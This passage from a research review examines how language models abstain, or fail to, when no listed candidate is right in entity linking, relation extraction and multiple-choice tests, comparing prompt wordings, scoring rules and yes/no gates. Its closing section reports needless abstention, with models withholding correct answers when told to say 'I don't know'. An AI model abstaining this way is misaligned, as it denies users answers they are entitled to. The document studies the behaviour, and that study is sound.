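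The study includes larger models in its other experiments, but tests abstention only on these two small ones. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* covers the newest models with paired figures, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.6 Flash. It used questions about long passages, removed the answers to two in five of the questions, and included "none of these" in every list of options. Gemini 3.8 Flash made a forced choice on 10.3% of the questions without an answer and abstained wrongly on 18.0% of the others. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, the rates were 12.0% and 27.0%. The other nine models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and eight open models from the Gemma, Qwen and gpt-oss families, had forced-choice rates of 24% to 56% and false-abstention rates of 9% to 27%.

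The two newest models therefore made the opposite error more often. Given 100 questions, 40 without an answer, Gemini 3.8 Flash would abstain correctly on about 36 of those 40 and wrongly on about 11 of the other 60. That is 47 abstentions when 40 were needed, with a precision of 77%. The researchers turned off extended reasoning wherever they could, so the models may do better in normal use.

Abstention rates also depend heavily on the question format, so a published rate means little unless the format is known. The earlier figures from this study, with forced choices on 12% to 97.5% of questions, come from a version in which only the instructions allowed "none". Printing "none" as an option lowered the range to 10% to 56%. In a third version, the models matched five questions at once to a shared pool of options, and again only the instructions allowed "none". Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite then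 made forced choices on 69.8% of questions, up from 24.2% with the printed option, while its false abstentions fell from 16.4% to 4.6%.

The wording of the abstention option can also affect how often a model chooses it. Tam and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model correctly chose "None of the above" on 32.3% of questions, but the equivalent option "Answer not found" on only 13.4%.

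### Reading the three figures together

Polat and colleagues report all three figures for their combined prompt, on datasets that include news, web pages and social media. Each model chose from 16 candidates, supplied by Wikipedia's own search, a keyword search or a search model trained for entity linking. Each cell below gives the abstention rate, abstention precision and abstention recall, as percentages.

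| Model | Wikipedia search (12.1% missing) | Keyword search (9.6% missing) | Trained search (4.9% missing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.9 / 75.9 / 36.5 | 4.8 / 75.0 / 39.9 | 4.4 / 49.4 / 42.9 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 3.8 / 70.9 / 29.3 | 5.4 / 75.0 / 45.3 | 3.2 / 59.1 / 35.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.3 / 60.7 / 38.9 | 8.3 / 63.0 / 51.9 | 6.5 / 40.5 / 43.5 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 7.1 / 63.5 / 22.0 | 7.0 / 67.9 / 31.0 | 1.1 / 54.4 / 8.2 |
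| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 1.8 / 67.6 / 14.5 | 2.0 / 66.3 / 14.3 | 2.7 / 34.3 / 16.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.8 / 52.0 / 43.6 | 8.7 / 56.1 / 55.9 | 6.9 / 35.9 / 49.5 |

The last two models had brief extra training on 1,000 examples. The others worked from the prompt alone.

With Wikipedia search, every model abstained less often than answers were missing. GPT-5.4-mini abstained on 3.8% of names, although 12.1% of answers were missing. Even if all its abstentions had been right, it would have caught only 31% of the missing answers (3.8/12.1). Santini and colleagues describe this pattern.

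The trained search is a counterexample. Out of 1,000 names, Qwen3-32B would abstain 65 times when only 49 abstentions were needed. It would make 23 to 28 forced choices and 39 to 44 false abstentions, depending on whether we calculate from its recall or its precision. Prompting it to abstain more would fix some of the forced choices but probably cause more false abstentions. Its main problem here was choosing which lists to reject, and Qwen3-8B shows the same pattern.

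Every model had its lowest precision with the trained search, partly because the missing-answer rate was lower. For GPT-4o-mini, reducing that rate from 9.6% to 4.9% with unchanged error rates would lower precision from 75% to about 60%, but it fell to 49.4%. Polat and colleagues suggest that the trained search returns more similar candidates, which makes the choice harder.

The historical experiment also tested Mistral-Small-24B, which reached a recall of 62.4% on French newspapers with the single prompt. Here, its recall was between 8.2% and 31.0%. The two tests used different prompts, languages and texts. The historical test also counted only names labelled NIL, while Polat and colleagues counted entries that the search had missed. Recall depends on the prompt and the lists as well as the model, so a developer can't assume that a figure measured on one system will hold for another.

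The precision and recall figures call for caution because they are simple averages over the nine datasets, so each dataset counts equally however few missing answers it has. In one dataset, Wikipedia search missed only 0.5% of the right entries. If all names counted equally, recall would be precision times the abstention rate, divided by the missing-answer rate. For Mistral-Small-24B with Wikipedia search, this formula gives 37%, while the reported average is 22.0%. For GPT-5.4-mini, it gives 22%, while the reported average is 29.3%. Counts of correct and wrong abstentions for each dataset would remove the ambiguity.

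The missing-answer rate for Wikipedia search is also uncertain. Polat and colleagues separately report that this search put the right entry among its top 16 candidates for 93.3% of names, which would leave 6.7% missing rather than 12.1%. The corresponding figures for the other two searches agree exactly. The precision and recall figures fit 12.1% better for most models, but if 6.7% is right, Mistral-Small-24B and both Qwen models abstained slightly too often with Wikipedia search rather than too rarely.

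### The same fault in relation extraction

In relation extraction, the candidates are labels such as "used for" or "part of", and abstaining means answering "no relation". Wan, Cheng and colleagues (2023) observed in *GPT-RE* that GPT-3 tended to assign a relation to unrelated pairs of entities, which they called "overpredicting". They gave the model a few solved examples in each prompt and tested it on datasets with different shares of unrelated pairs.

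With randomly chosen examples, GPT-3 had an F1 score of 70.0 on SemEval, where 17.4% of pairs are unrelated. It scored 17.9 on SciERC, a collection of abstracts from AI papers, where 90.2% of pairs are unrelated, and 9.0 on ACE05, where 95.6% are. The datasets also differ in subject and labels, so unrelated pairs don't explain the whole drop. Choosing more relevant examples raised the scores to 91.9, 69.0 and 68.7, but GPT-3 still recognised fewer of the unrelated pairs than models trained for the task.

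Wan and colleagues also point out that many pairs marked as unrelated do have a relation, but not one on the list of labels. This resembles the problem with "an embryo", because a model that picks the nearest label is wrong under the rules but has not invented a connection.

*Hallucination-Resistant Relation Extraction via Dependency-Aware Sentence Simplification and Two-tiered Hierarchical Refinement* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) measures how often models assert a relation between unrelated pairs of entities. This false-relation rate is 100% minus abstention recall. On SciERC, Qwen2.5-14B asserted a relation for 1,430 of 1,475 unrelated pairs (96.9%), although it could choose the label "no relation".

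They report 100% precision for the model's 45 correct "no relation" answers, but they calculated it only on the unrelated pairs, where a false abstention is impossible. The model also got 603 related pairs wrong, and at least 525 of those errors were false relation labels. It may therefore have answered "no relation" for up to 78 related pairs, though some of these outputs may have been unreadable. In the worst case, precision across all pairs was 45 out of 123, or 37%.

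With a plain prompt, the same model had an average false-relation rate of 80.7% across eight datasets, ranging from 55.6% on a news dataset to 100% on another. Adding solved examples to the prompt lowered the average to 53.6%. DEPTH, Yang and colleagues' system, lowered it to 7.9% by simplifying each sentence, training the model with rewards and rechecking all the pairs in a sentence together.

The larger Qwen2.5-72B still asserted a relation for 86.9% of the unrelated pairs on SciERC with a plain prompt. Yang and colleagues report both its precision (96.0%) and its recall (13.2%) on "no relation", which show that it was nearly always right when it abstained but seldom abstained. With DEPTH, its recall rose to 94.5% and its precision fell only to 91.8%, so the system did not raise recall simply by rejecting everything.

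## Why models favour a listed candidate

Models often pick a candidate when none is right, and Santini and colleagues claim that asking them to choose or abstain in one prompt makes this worse. What causes the error may not explain why combining the tasks makes it worse, because a separate gate prompt gives the same list to the same model with the same training. Most of the evidence comes from models released in early 2025 or before, so it is better evidence of causes than of how often current models fail.

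### One "none" against many candidates

Suppose a model gives a score to each candidate and to "none", and outputs whichever scores highest. When the right answer is missing, "none" has to outscore every wrong candidate, including the most convincing one. If it outscores each candidate with probability *p*, and these outcomes are independent, then for *k* candidates

P(abstain) = p^k

If "none" outscores each candidate 95% of the time (*p* = 0.95), the model abstains on 60% of lists of 10 candidates, 36% of lists of 20 and 8% of lists of 50. For the model to abstain on 90% of lists of 50, *p* would have to be 0.998.

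The outcomes are almost certainly correlated, because every candidate on a list is compared with the same "none" score and candidates from one search tend to resemble each other. If the outcomes were perfectly correlated, the model would abstain on 95% of lists of any length. Abstention should therefore fall as lists grow, but more slowly than the formula predicts.

Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) varied the length of the list in *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways*. They gave five models 300 arithmetic word problems and 300 puzzles that require deductions from a few facts. The last option was always "Something else". In one version it was the right answer to every question, and either four or ten wrong options came before it. The table shows how often three of the models chose it, in percent. The "predicted" column applies the formula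 to the result for four wrong options.

| Task | Model | Four wrong options | Ten wrong options, predicted | Ten wrong options, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | GPT-4o | 97.7 | 94.3 | 95.7 |
| | GPT-3.5 | 16.7 | 1.1 | 11.3 |
| | Llama 3 8B | 19.0 | 1.6 | 14.0 |
| Deduction | GPT-4o | 83.7 | 64.0 | 76.0 |
| | GPT-3.5 | 10.7 | 0.4 | 2.7 |
| | Llama 3 8B | 21.0 | 2.0 | 15.0 |

Abstention fell in all six rows, but by less than independence would imply. Of the other two models, which were smaller or weaker, Llama 3.2 1B also abstained less on the longer lists, while Gemma 7B abstained slightly more, though never on more than 5.3% of questions. The evidence is modest because the changes on arithmetic were not statistically significant for GPT-4o or the Llama models. Longer lists also made some models worse at finding the right answer when it was listed. GPT-3.5's score on such arithmetic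 questions fell from 83.7% to 71.7%, so length causes difficulties unrelated to "none".

The similarity of the candidates matters as well as their number. *LELA* includes a test on phrases describing job skills, 813 of which had no entry in the knowledge base. The prompt always listed ten candidates, plus "None of the candidates". Qwen3-30B abstained on 39.1% of these 813 phrases when a keyword search supplied the candidates, but on 28.0% when they came from a search that compares meanings. The rate for Qwen3-4B fell from 14.9% to 8.4%. The second search was better at finding right entries, so it probably also returned more convincing wrong ones.

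Models can also abstain too often when the list is long. In the historical experiment, the single prompt led to too many abstentions on the German commentaries, where each list had 50 candidates.

This doesn't show that a gate would do better, because a gate also has to establish that all the candidates are wrong. Suppose it answers yes whenever at least one candidate looks good enough, and each wrong candidate has a 5% chance of doing so. If those chances are independent, the gate rejects only 8% of lists of 50 wrong candidates, the same as before.

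A gate could abstain less often than a combined prompt. Suppose a model gives each of four candidates a probability of 15% and "none" a probability of 40%. In a combined prompt, "none" is the most likely output. In a gate, the four candidates' probabilities add up to a 60% probability of "yes". Competition between candidates helps to explain forced choice in general, but it gives no clear reason to expect more forced choice from a combined prompt than from a gate.

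### Probabilities that must add up to one

Research on an older kind of system offers a more specific reason to separate the two decisions. Hu, Wei and colleagues (2018), in *Read + Verify*, worked with models trained to find the answer to a question in a passage, or to report that the passage doesn't contain one. Earlier models of this type gave a score to each possible answer and another to "no answer", then converted all the scores into probabilities that add up to one. With *z* as the score for "no answer" and *s₁*, *s₂* and so on as the scores for the possible answers, the probability of "no answer" is

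e^z / (e^z + e^s₁ + e^s₂ + …)

An overconfident score for one answer therefore lowers the probability of "no answer", even if *z* is accurate. Many weak answers together can have the same effect. If every answer scores 3 points below "no answer", the probability of "no answer" is 67% with 10 possible answers, 50% with 20 and 29% with 50. "No answer" still has the highest score in each case, so a system that picks the top option would abstain, but one that abstains only when the probability of "no answer" is above a fixed threshold might not.

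Hu and colleagues kept the shared probabilities but added a training objective that scored "no answer" as a separate yes/no decision. When they removed this objective, accuracy at detecting unanswerable questions fell from 73.1% to 69.8%, while performance on questions with an answer barely changed. They concluded that the two tasks conflict.

The 3.3-point drop probably overstates the conflict. The weaker version still had another new objective, which trained the model to find a plausible answer to every question, even unanswerable ones. Without either objective, accuracy was 71.4%, so the two together gained only 1.7 points. They also made the model abstain more in general, so it detected about 80% of unanswerable questions instead of 75% but wrongly rejected 34% of answerable ones instead of 31%.

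This is direct evidence of a conflict within one trained system, but only an analogy for prompted language models. A language model also turns scores into probabilities that add up to one when it chooses its next word. But the same is true when it answers "yes" or "no", so outputs still compete for probability at a gate, and only the set of competing outputs changes.

### Instructions that assume an answer exists

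*LELA* instructs the model to "determine the most appropriate entity from the candidates". Only the list item "None of the candidates" indicates that they may all be wrong. If such wording leads models to pick a candidate when none is right, changing it should change how often they abstain, even if the options stay the same.

Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024), in *Wait, that's not an option*, used simple sums to test the effect of instructions. For example, they asked for 0 + 0 and offered the answers 1 and 4. The prompt included the instruction "Respond solely with A or B" and had no "none" option. A model passed if it pointed out that neither answer was right or gave the correct sum.

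GPT-4o answered every question correctly when one of the two options was right but never passed when both were wrong. A warning that the answer might not be among the options raised its pass rate to only 0.9%. The same warning raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate from 0.1% to 99% and lowered GPT-4o-mini's from 58% to 37%.

In another version, Góral and colleagues replaced the numbers with unrelated nouns, such as "elephant" and "rocket". GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku consistently picked one, while Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2-Math-7B always refused. Instruction-following explains these choices better than competition between convincing candidates, because "elephant" is not a plausible answer to a sum.

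In one test, removing "Respond solely with A or B" raised the pass rate from 9% to 84%. The same change raised the rate only from 0% to 39% when the prompt warned that the model might not be able to choose, but from 0% to 95% when the prompt ordered it to choose exactly one option. Instructions that assume an answer cannot explain why the model passed more often with the order than with the warning.

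Removing the sentence made the instruction less restrictive, but it also gave the model room to write out the sum, which by itself could produce the correct answer and so a pass. The test therefore doesn't separate the effects of these two changes. Góral and colleagues found that asking models to reason step by step also raised pass rates substantially.

Of the explanations, the instruction most directly predicts extra harm from a combined prompt, because telling a model to select a candidate implies that one is right. With a gate, the model is instead asked whether any candidate is right. Extending Góral and colleagues' results to combined prompts is conjecture, though, because they tested prompts that gave no permission to abstain, and a combined prompt does give it. In two tests described earlier, models rejected lists of unrelated options almost every time when "None of the above" was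 available. If the instruction does cause extra harm in combined prompts, rewording the prompt might work as well as splitting it.

### Training that rewards guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that common tests encourage models to guess. These tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gives partial credit.

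*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes stating in each question that a right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. Answering then raises the expected score only if the model's chance of being right is above *t*. For *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points.

The argument doesn't apply directly to a list that includes "none", because "none" can be right and earn the point. A model that maximises its score should choose "none" whenever it is the most likely option. Suppose one candidate has a 40% chance of being right, another 25% and "none" 35%. The model should pick the first candidate, but "none" will be right in 35% of such cases, and those picks will be forced choices. Scoring by accuracy can therefore justify some forced choices, but not those where "none" is clearly the most likely answer.

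A model trained on many multiple-choice questions, nearly all with a right option, may also have learned that one of the options is always right. Kalai and colleagues prove which strategy scores best under this kind of grading, but their proof doesn't establish how much of a model's guessing comes from that grading.

Comparing the same model at different stages of training gives more direct evidence. The table shows pass rates, in percent, from the test by Góral and colleagues when models were given two wrong answers and no warning. A base model has learned only to continue text. Instruction tuning trains it on examples of instructions and responses, and preference training adjusts it towards responses that people prefer.

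| Model | Base | After instruction tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Math-7B | 99.0 | – | 16.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.9 | – | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 80.0 | – | 39.0 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 92.0 | 12.0 | 100.0 |

All three Qwen models did worse after training. DeepSeekMath did much worse after instruction tuning but passed every time after preference training, so preference training doesn't always cause the fault.

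The base models may also score high because they follow the required format less closely. In an example that asked for step-by-step reasoning, the Qwen2-Math base model wrote out the sum, noted that the result was not among the options, then invented and answered further questions. A model that ignores "Respond solely with A or B" has more chances to pass, even if it is no better at recognising a list with no right answer.

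Góral and colleagues suspect that people tend to pick a listed answer even when none is right, and that their ratings pass this habit on to models. They gave 50 people a quiz that included three questions with no correct option, and 14 people failed to spot any of the three. They also checked 50 mathematical examples from a public dataset of human preferences and found that over 40% of the preferred answers were wrong. They did not test whether training on such data causes models to pick a listed answer when none is right.

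In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) followed one model through successive stages of training. Their benchmark has more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including ones with false premises or missing information. Instruction tuning and preference training raised abstention recall on most kinds of question, the opposite of the pattern in the Qwen models. The exception was questions whose context lacked necessary information, where recall fell sharply during instruction tuning.

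The next stage, which rewarded the model for answers that a program could verify as correct, lowered abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two models trained for extended reasoning with the versions they were made from. Abstention was 24% lower on average in the reasoning models. Their reasoning often expressed uncertainty, but they still gave a definite answer.

In the arithmetic test, where step-by-step reasoning helped, working out the sum produces a number that is visibly missing from the list. When a question is unanswerable, though, a reasoning model can invent the missing information and carry on, which Kirichenko and colleagues often observed.

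These comparisons show that training changes how often models abstain, though not always in the same direction. Training alone cannot explain why the same model responds differently to two prompts, unless practice on multiple-choice questions created a habit that selection prompts trigger and yes/no questions do not. None of these studies tests for such a habit.

### Choosing the least wrong option

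Another possibility is that models rank the options and take the best one without judging whether it is right. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* tests this on questions that each model had answered correctly in every ordering of the options. The researchers turned each option into a separate yes/no question. On general-knowledge questions, GPT-4o accepted 95.1% of the right options but also 27.0% of the wrong ones. Llama 3 70B accepted 97.2% of the right options and 58.3% of the wrong ones. A model can therefore pick the right option reliably while accepting many of the others when each is presented alone.

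The paper also found that models gave the strongest wrong option 84% to 99% as much confidence as the right one. However, the figures for wrong options include only those the model had accepted, so the gap is usually larger than it appears here.

Song and colleagues provide evidence that missing knowledge is not the main problem. They checked the models' written working as well as their final choices. On arithmetic problems with four wrong options and "Something else" as the right answer, GPT-3.5's working was entirely correct 80.0% of the time, but it chose "Something else" only 16.7% of the time. It therefore calculated the right number but failed to choose "Something else" on at least 63.3% of the problems. Llama 3 8B did the same on at least 57.7%. GPT-4o did not have this problem, and sometimes chose "Something else" correctly after a mistake in its working.

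Some models kept recalculating to make their result match a listed number. Song and colleagues analysed the faulty outputs on a version of the arithmetic test in which "Something else" was the right answer to one question in five. Such recalculation accounted for about 29% of the faulty outputs from Gemma 7B and 14% of those from Llama 3 8B.

Song and colleagues also report that models often picked the number closest to their own result. Góral and colleagues found only a slight preference for the closer of two wrong numbers, which models chose about 53% of the time. The difference may arise because Song and colleagues' models usually had a written result to compare with the options, while Góral and colleagues told their models to answer with a single letter. Without a result to compare, a model has little basis for judging which number is least wrong.

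The recalculation errors show that a list can influence a model's reasoning as well as its final choice. This could affect a gate too, since it also includes the list. Requesting an answer before showing any candidates would avoid that influence, but the prompt would no longer be a gate in the sense used here.

### Familiar candidates

A model could also favour a candidate because it is familiar. Its training data contains far more about a famous person than about an obscure one, so when the right entry is missing, the model may treat a famous namesake as a good match. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* reports that models prefer popular options in multiple-choice questions.

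Favouring popular entries is often a good strategy in entity linking. Across the nine standard test sets in *LELA*, always choosing the entry most often linked to a name is right for 64.7% of names on average. But it is right only 14.9% of the time on a test set where the text refers to an obscure person or place that shares a name with a famous one.

Language models do much better than this rule when the obscure entry is available. In the same test set, the candidate lists contained the right entry for 56.7% of names, and the system using Magistral Small chose it for 48.9%, or 86% of the names it could have got right. On the matching set, where the text refers to the famous namesake, the equivalent figure was 91%. Popularity seems to reduce this system's accuracy only slightly when the right entry is on the list.

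These results don't show what happens when the obscure entry is missing and the famous one remains. A removal test could compare lists whose best remaining candidate is famous with lists whose best remaining candidate is obscure but fits the text equally well. If familiarity matters, forced choices should be more common when that candidate is famous. The model would see the same famous name with a gate, so familiarity could cause forced choices in general, but it has no obvious link to combined prompts.

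### Why a separate yes/no question might help

There are two main reasons to use a gate, which is a yes-or-no prompt about whether a match exists. First, it doesn't presuppose a match, as an instruction to select a candidate does. Second, it calls for an absolute judgement, whereas a model can answer a selection prompt just by ranking the candidates, as models tend to do. A gate also removes the candidates' names and identifiers from the possible outputs.

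Song and colleagues' results appear to support this. GPT-3.5 rejected a single wrong answer to an arithmetic problem 96.7% of the time in a true/false question. If it rejected each of four wrong answers independently at that rate, it would reject all four 87% of the time, but it chose "Something else" on only 16.7% of lists. The comparison is uneven, though, because the wrong answers in the true/false questions were random numbers of the right length, while the lists included numbers within 5% or 20% of the right answer.

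GPT-3.5 was also inclined to answer "False". It rejected 24% of the right answers to the arithmetic problems. On the deduction puzzles, it rejected 93% of the wrong answers but also 84% of the right ones, so its high rejection rate for wrong answers mostly reflects a preference for answering "False". Gemma 7B tended to accept answers on arithmetic, including 98% of the right ones and 90% of the wrong ones. A gate built on GPT-3.5 might cause many false abstentions, and one built on Gemma might pass nearly every list.

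Small changes in wording can shift this tendency. When Song and colleagues replaced "True or False" with "Yes or No", GPT-3.5 accepted 49.0% of right answers on arithmetic, down from 75.7%. When they also told it to solve the problem first, the wording made almost no difference (80.3% and 80.0%).

Seeing the options together can make it easier for a model to reject them all. In the yes/no tests in *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option*, GPT-4o judged options individually and rejected 73.0% of the wrong ones on the general-knowledge questions. If its errors were independent, it would reject all three wrong options on roughly 39% of questions. When "None of the above" replaced the right option, GPT-4o chose it on 60.3% of questions. Across seven models and two sets of questions, the actual rate was higher than this rough estimate in 12 of 14 comparisons. One likely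 reason is that wrongly accepted options cluster in the same questions. These results give no sign that competing options made "none" harder to choose than separate judgements would suggest.

Comparing candidates also helps a model select the right one. Before the final choice, the system in *LELA* uses a smaller model to judge each candidate separately, and ranks the candidates by how strongly that model prefers "yes" over "no". On names from the Forgotten Realms fantasy setting, this kept the right entry in the top ten about 98% of the time when the search had found it. But it ranked the right entry first for only 31% of those names, while a larger model that saw the top ten together chose it for 89%. The models differ in size, so these results don't isolate the effect of comparison, but they suggest that a gate would lose useful information if it considered each candidate alone.

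Older question-answering systems offer a closer parallel to a second step. Hu and colleagues added a separately trained verifier that checked the proposed answer against the sentence it came from. Overall accuracy at detecting unanswerable questions rose from 73.1% to 77.1%. In their error breakdown, the share of answerable questions wrongly rejected fell from about 34% to 23%, but the share of unanswerable questions caught also fell, from about 80% to 76%. The verifier helped mainly by preventing false abstentions, whereas a gate is meant to stop the system from answering unanswerable questions.

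*U-Net* (2018) takes the opposite approach, training one model both to find an answer and to check that one exists, because both tasks depend on understanding the same text. The same argument applies to identifying a person named in a newspaper. To decide whether any candidate is Marie Pospischil, a model has to compare her profession and dates with each entry, and choosing a candidate requires mostly the same comparisons.

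Santini and colleagues' gate differs from all these yes/no tests because the model answers one question about a whole list of 20 to 50 candidates. The model could find the best match and judge only that one, so the gate would repeat the selection and add a check. It could also answer yes because several candidates look vaguely right. The idea that a gate produces a better absolute judgement is therefore still a conjecture. Even if that idea is false, the extra chance to abstain would raise recall.

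## Wording the option to abstain within one prompt

The easiest way to reduce forced choices is to reword the option to abstain within one prompt, which takes no training and no second call to the model. In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) compared three wordings. The best one reduced forced choices by 33% to 71%, depending on the model, compared with a prompt that only stated the scoring. They did not test whether it also led models to reject lists that contained the answer.

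### Nine models without a right option

Kim and Jung ran a removal test on ten-option mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. They started with 1,237 questions and excluded 47 whose official answer was in doubt and 72 for which another option might also be right. One of the 72 asks for the ratio of 15 toucans to 60 parrots, and its options include both 1:04 and 15:60. They then deleted the right option from each of the remaining 1,118 questions, leaving nine wrong options.

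Under the scoring rule in the prompt, a right answer earned 4 points, a wrong answer lost 1 and ABSTAIN scored 0. The prompt also included the instruction "If none of the given choices is correct, answer ABSTAIN" and a request for reasoning before the final answer. The models also answered the original questions three times, without the option to abstain. The last column of the table covers only the questions that a model got right all three times. All figures are percentages.

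| Model | Accuracy on original questions | Forced choices, all questions | Forced choices, reliably solved questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.0-Flash | 96.2 | 9.9 | 9.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.4 | 11.0 | 8.6 |
| GPT-5 | 98.3 | 11.6 | 10.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 97.5 | 14.4 | 12.8 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 96.5 | 16.2 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5-nano | 94.1 | 18.9 | 15.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7 | 20.7 | 19.4 |
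| GPT-4.1-mini | 95.3 | 31.0 | 27.6 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 78.1 | 52.2 | 45.5 |

Forced-choice rates are only slightly lower on questions the models reliably solve, so missing knowledge explains few of the forced choices. Accuracy also predicts abstention poorly. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini-3.0-Flash were about equally accurate, but Sonnet made twice as many forced choices. Qwen3-8B's true rate may be higher than its low reported rate, which excludes the 23% of its replies that were incomplete or unreadable. The GPT-5 and Gemini models ran at a low reasoning setting and might do better at a higher one.

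In two replies, GPT-5-mini solved the problem but still chose a wrong option. In one, it calculated the sum of a series as 1.58198, found that 1.581 was no longer listed, and picked 1.618 as the closest option. In the other, it worked out that the answer was 3 and wrote that 3 was not among the choices. It then recalled a related problem whose answer is 6 and concluded that "the intended answer must be 6", treating the missing answer as a mistake in the question.

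Forced choices were much more common on 340 questions from a mix of subjects, each with only three wrong options left. GPT-5-mini made them on 46.5% and Qwen3-8B on 40.3%. Kim and Jung caution that the two sets differ in several ways. One likely reason for the gap is that a calculation gives the model an exact result to look for, while many other questions do not. Entity linking is closer to the mixed questions in this respect, so the mathematics results may understate how common forced choices are in that task.

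### A missing answer and an uncertain one

For six of the models, Kim and Jung kept the scoring the same and changed only the instruction about abstaining. One version said that the scoring rule allowed ABSTAIN and told the model to maximise its expected score. Another read "If you are unsure, answer ABSTAIN." The third was the instruction from the main test. The table gives forced-choice rates on reliably solved questions, in percent.

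| Model | Scoring only | "If you are unsure" | "If none of the given choices is correct" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.0-Flash | 31.2 | 32.5 | 9.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 23.5 | 21.5 | 12.8 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 21.7 | 22.8 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5-nano | 23.4 | 20.8 | 15.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 41.1 | 48.2 | 27.6 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 75.7 | 65.0 | 45.5 |
| Average | 36.1 | 35.1 | 20.7 |

Mentioning uncertainty barely changed the average and made GPT-4.1-mini worse. Mentioning the missing answer helped every model.

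The two instructions describe different situations. A model that has calculated 1.58198 has no reason to be unsure of its result, so "if you are unsure" doesn't apply, even though every option is wrong. With the quartet "from Naumann", the right composer may be on the list, but the text may not show which of several musical Naumanns is meant. The model should then be unsure, although it has no reason to think that the answer is missing. An instruction about uncertainty therefore fails to cover many missing-answer cases and encourages the model to abstain on hard items whose answer is listed.

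Of the three instructions, only the one about missing answers also warns the model that the list may be faulty. A similar warning had uneven effects in the test by Góral and colleagues, but their prompts did not permit the model to abstain. Kim and Jung paired the warning with a reply that models could use to abstain, which may be why all six of their models improved.

Their test could not reveal false abstentions, where the model abstains even though the right answer is listed, because every altered question lacked a right answer and the original questions did not allow abstention. How many false abstentions a developer can accept depends on how often the right answer is missing. For Gemini-3.0-Flash, the better wording prevents about 22 forced choices per 100 lists that lack the right answer. If 30% of lists lack it and both errors are equally bad, the wording is worthwhile as long as it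 makes the model reject fewer than 9.5% of the lists that contain the right answer. If only 4.9% lack it, the limit is 1.1%.

### When guessing is rational

Scoring rules offer another way to encourage abstention. Suppose a right answer earns *r* points, a wrong answer loses *c* and abstaining scores 0. If the model's best option has probability *p* of being right, the expected score for choosing it is

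pr − (1 − p)c

This is above zero when

p > c / (r + c)

Kim and Jung kept the reward at 4 points and tried penalties of 0.5, 1 and 2, which give thresholds of 11%, 20% and 33%. Forced-choice rates on reliably solved questions hardly changed with the penalty. The largest difference was 1.5 percentage points, for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite.

This might mean that the models ignored the penalty, but all three thresholds are low. If a model is certain that one of the nine remaining options is right but has no idea which, a random guess has an 11% chance of being correct, so at the smallest penalty the model loses nothing on average by guessing. A model confident in its own result should give each remaining option a probability near zero and abstain at every threshold. A model that gives the closest option a 50% chance of being the intended answer should choose it every time. The decision would depend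 on the penalty only if the model's confidence in an option were between 11% and 33%, which may be rare on questions it reliably solves.

Kim and Jung also varied the penalty only in prompts that included the instruction about missing answers. That instruction already specifies when to abstain, regardless of the score. A stronger test would use the scoring alone, with much larger penalties. With a reward of 4 points, a confidence threshold of 75% requires a penalty of 12 points, and a threshold of 90% requires 36.

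In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested thresholds of this size on short factual questions without listed options. The scoring rule came from a later version of Kalai and colleagues' proposal. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer earns nothing and abstaining earns *t*, so a model should answer only if its chance of being right is above *t*. The main results cover four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, each at three stages of training.

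With the threshold *t* at 0.75, these models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised this to 91%. Raising *t* from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 5.5 percentage points without that line and by 0.8 points with it, although a higher threshold should never make a model abstain less.

Four other models abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions with the added line, yet increased their rate by at most 3.4 points, so the limited room above 91% doesn't explain the result. That high rate was also too high for the lower threshold. Moon estimated each answer's chance of being right from the model's own true/false judgement, adjusted using questions with known answers. Answering only when this estimate was above 0.5 would have meant answering 46% of the questions and getting 71% of those right. With the added line, the models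 answered 7% of the questions.

Moon then stated the probability in the prompt, for example that a candidate answer had an 80% chance of being correct, and asked the models whether to give it or abstain. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, the models averaged 0.037. So misjudging their own chances was not the only reason they failed.

Other changes of wording had larger effects than the threshold. With *t* still at 0.75, two paraphrases of the rule produced abstention rates of 35% and 10%. A request to keep the reply to a few words lowered the rate to 9%. A plain sentence allowing the model to say "I don't know", with no scoring rule, produced 55%. A developer therefore can't set the abstention rate just by changing the threshold in the prompt, at least with small open models. Larger models may respond more to the threshold. In tests by Kalai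 and colleagues, four frontier models abstained more as it rose, although at 0.75 and 0.9 they all scored less than they would have by always abstaining.

### Needless abstention

Wording that encourages abstention can make models withhold correct answers. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models factual questions, many of them about obscure subjects, and told them to reply "I don't know" when uncertain. GPT-5 mini then answered only 29% of the questions, down from 97%, and Llama 3 8B answered 0.2%. By asking for a best guess after each abstention, the researchers found that GPT-5 mini had withheld 53% of the answers it would have got right.

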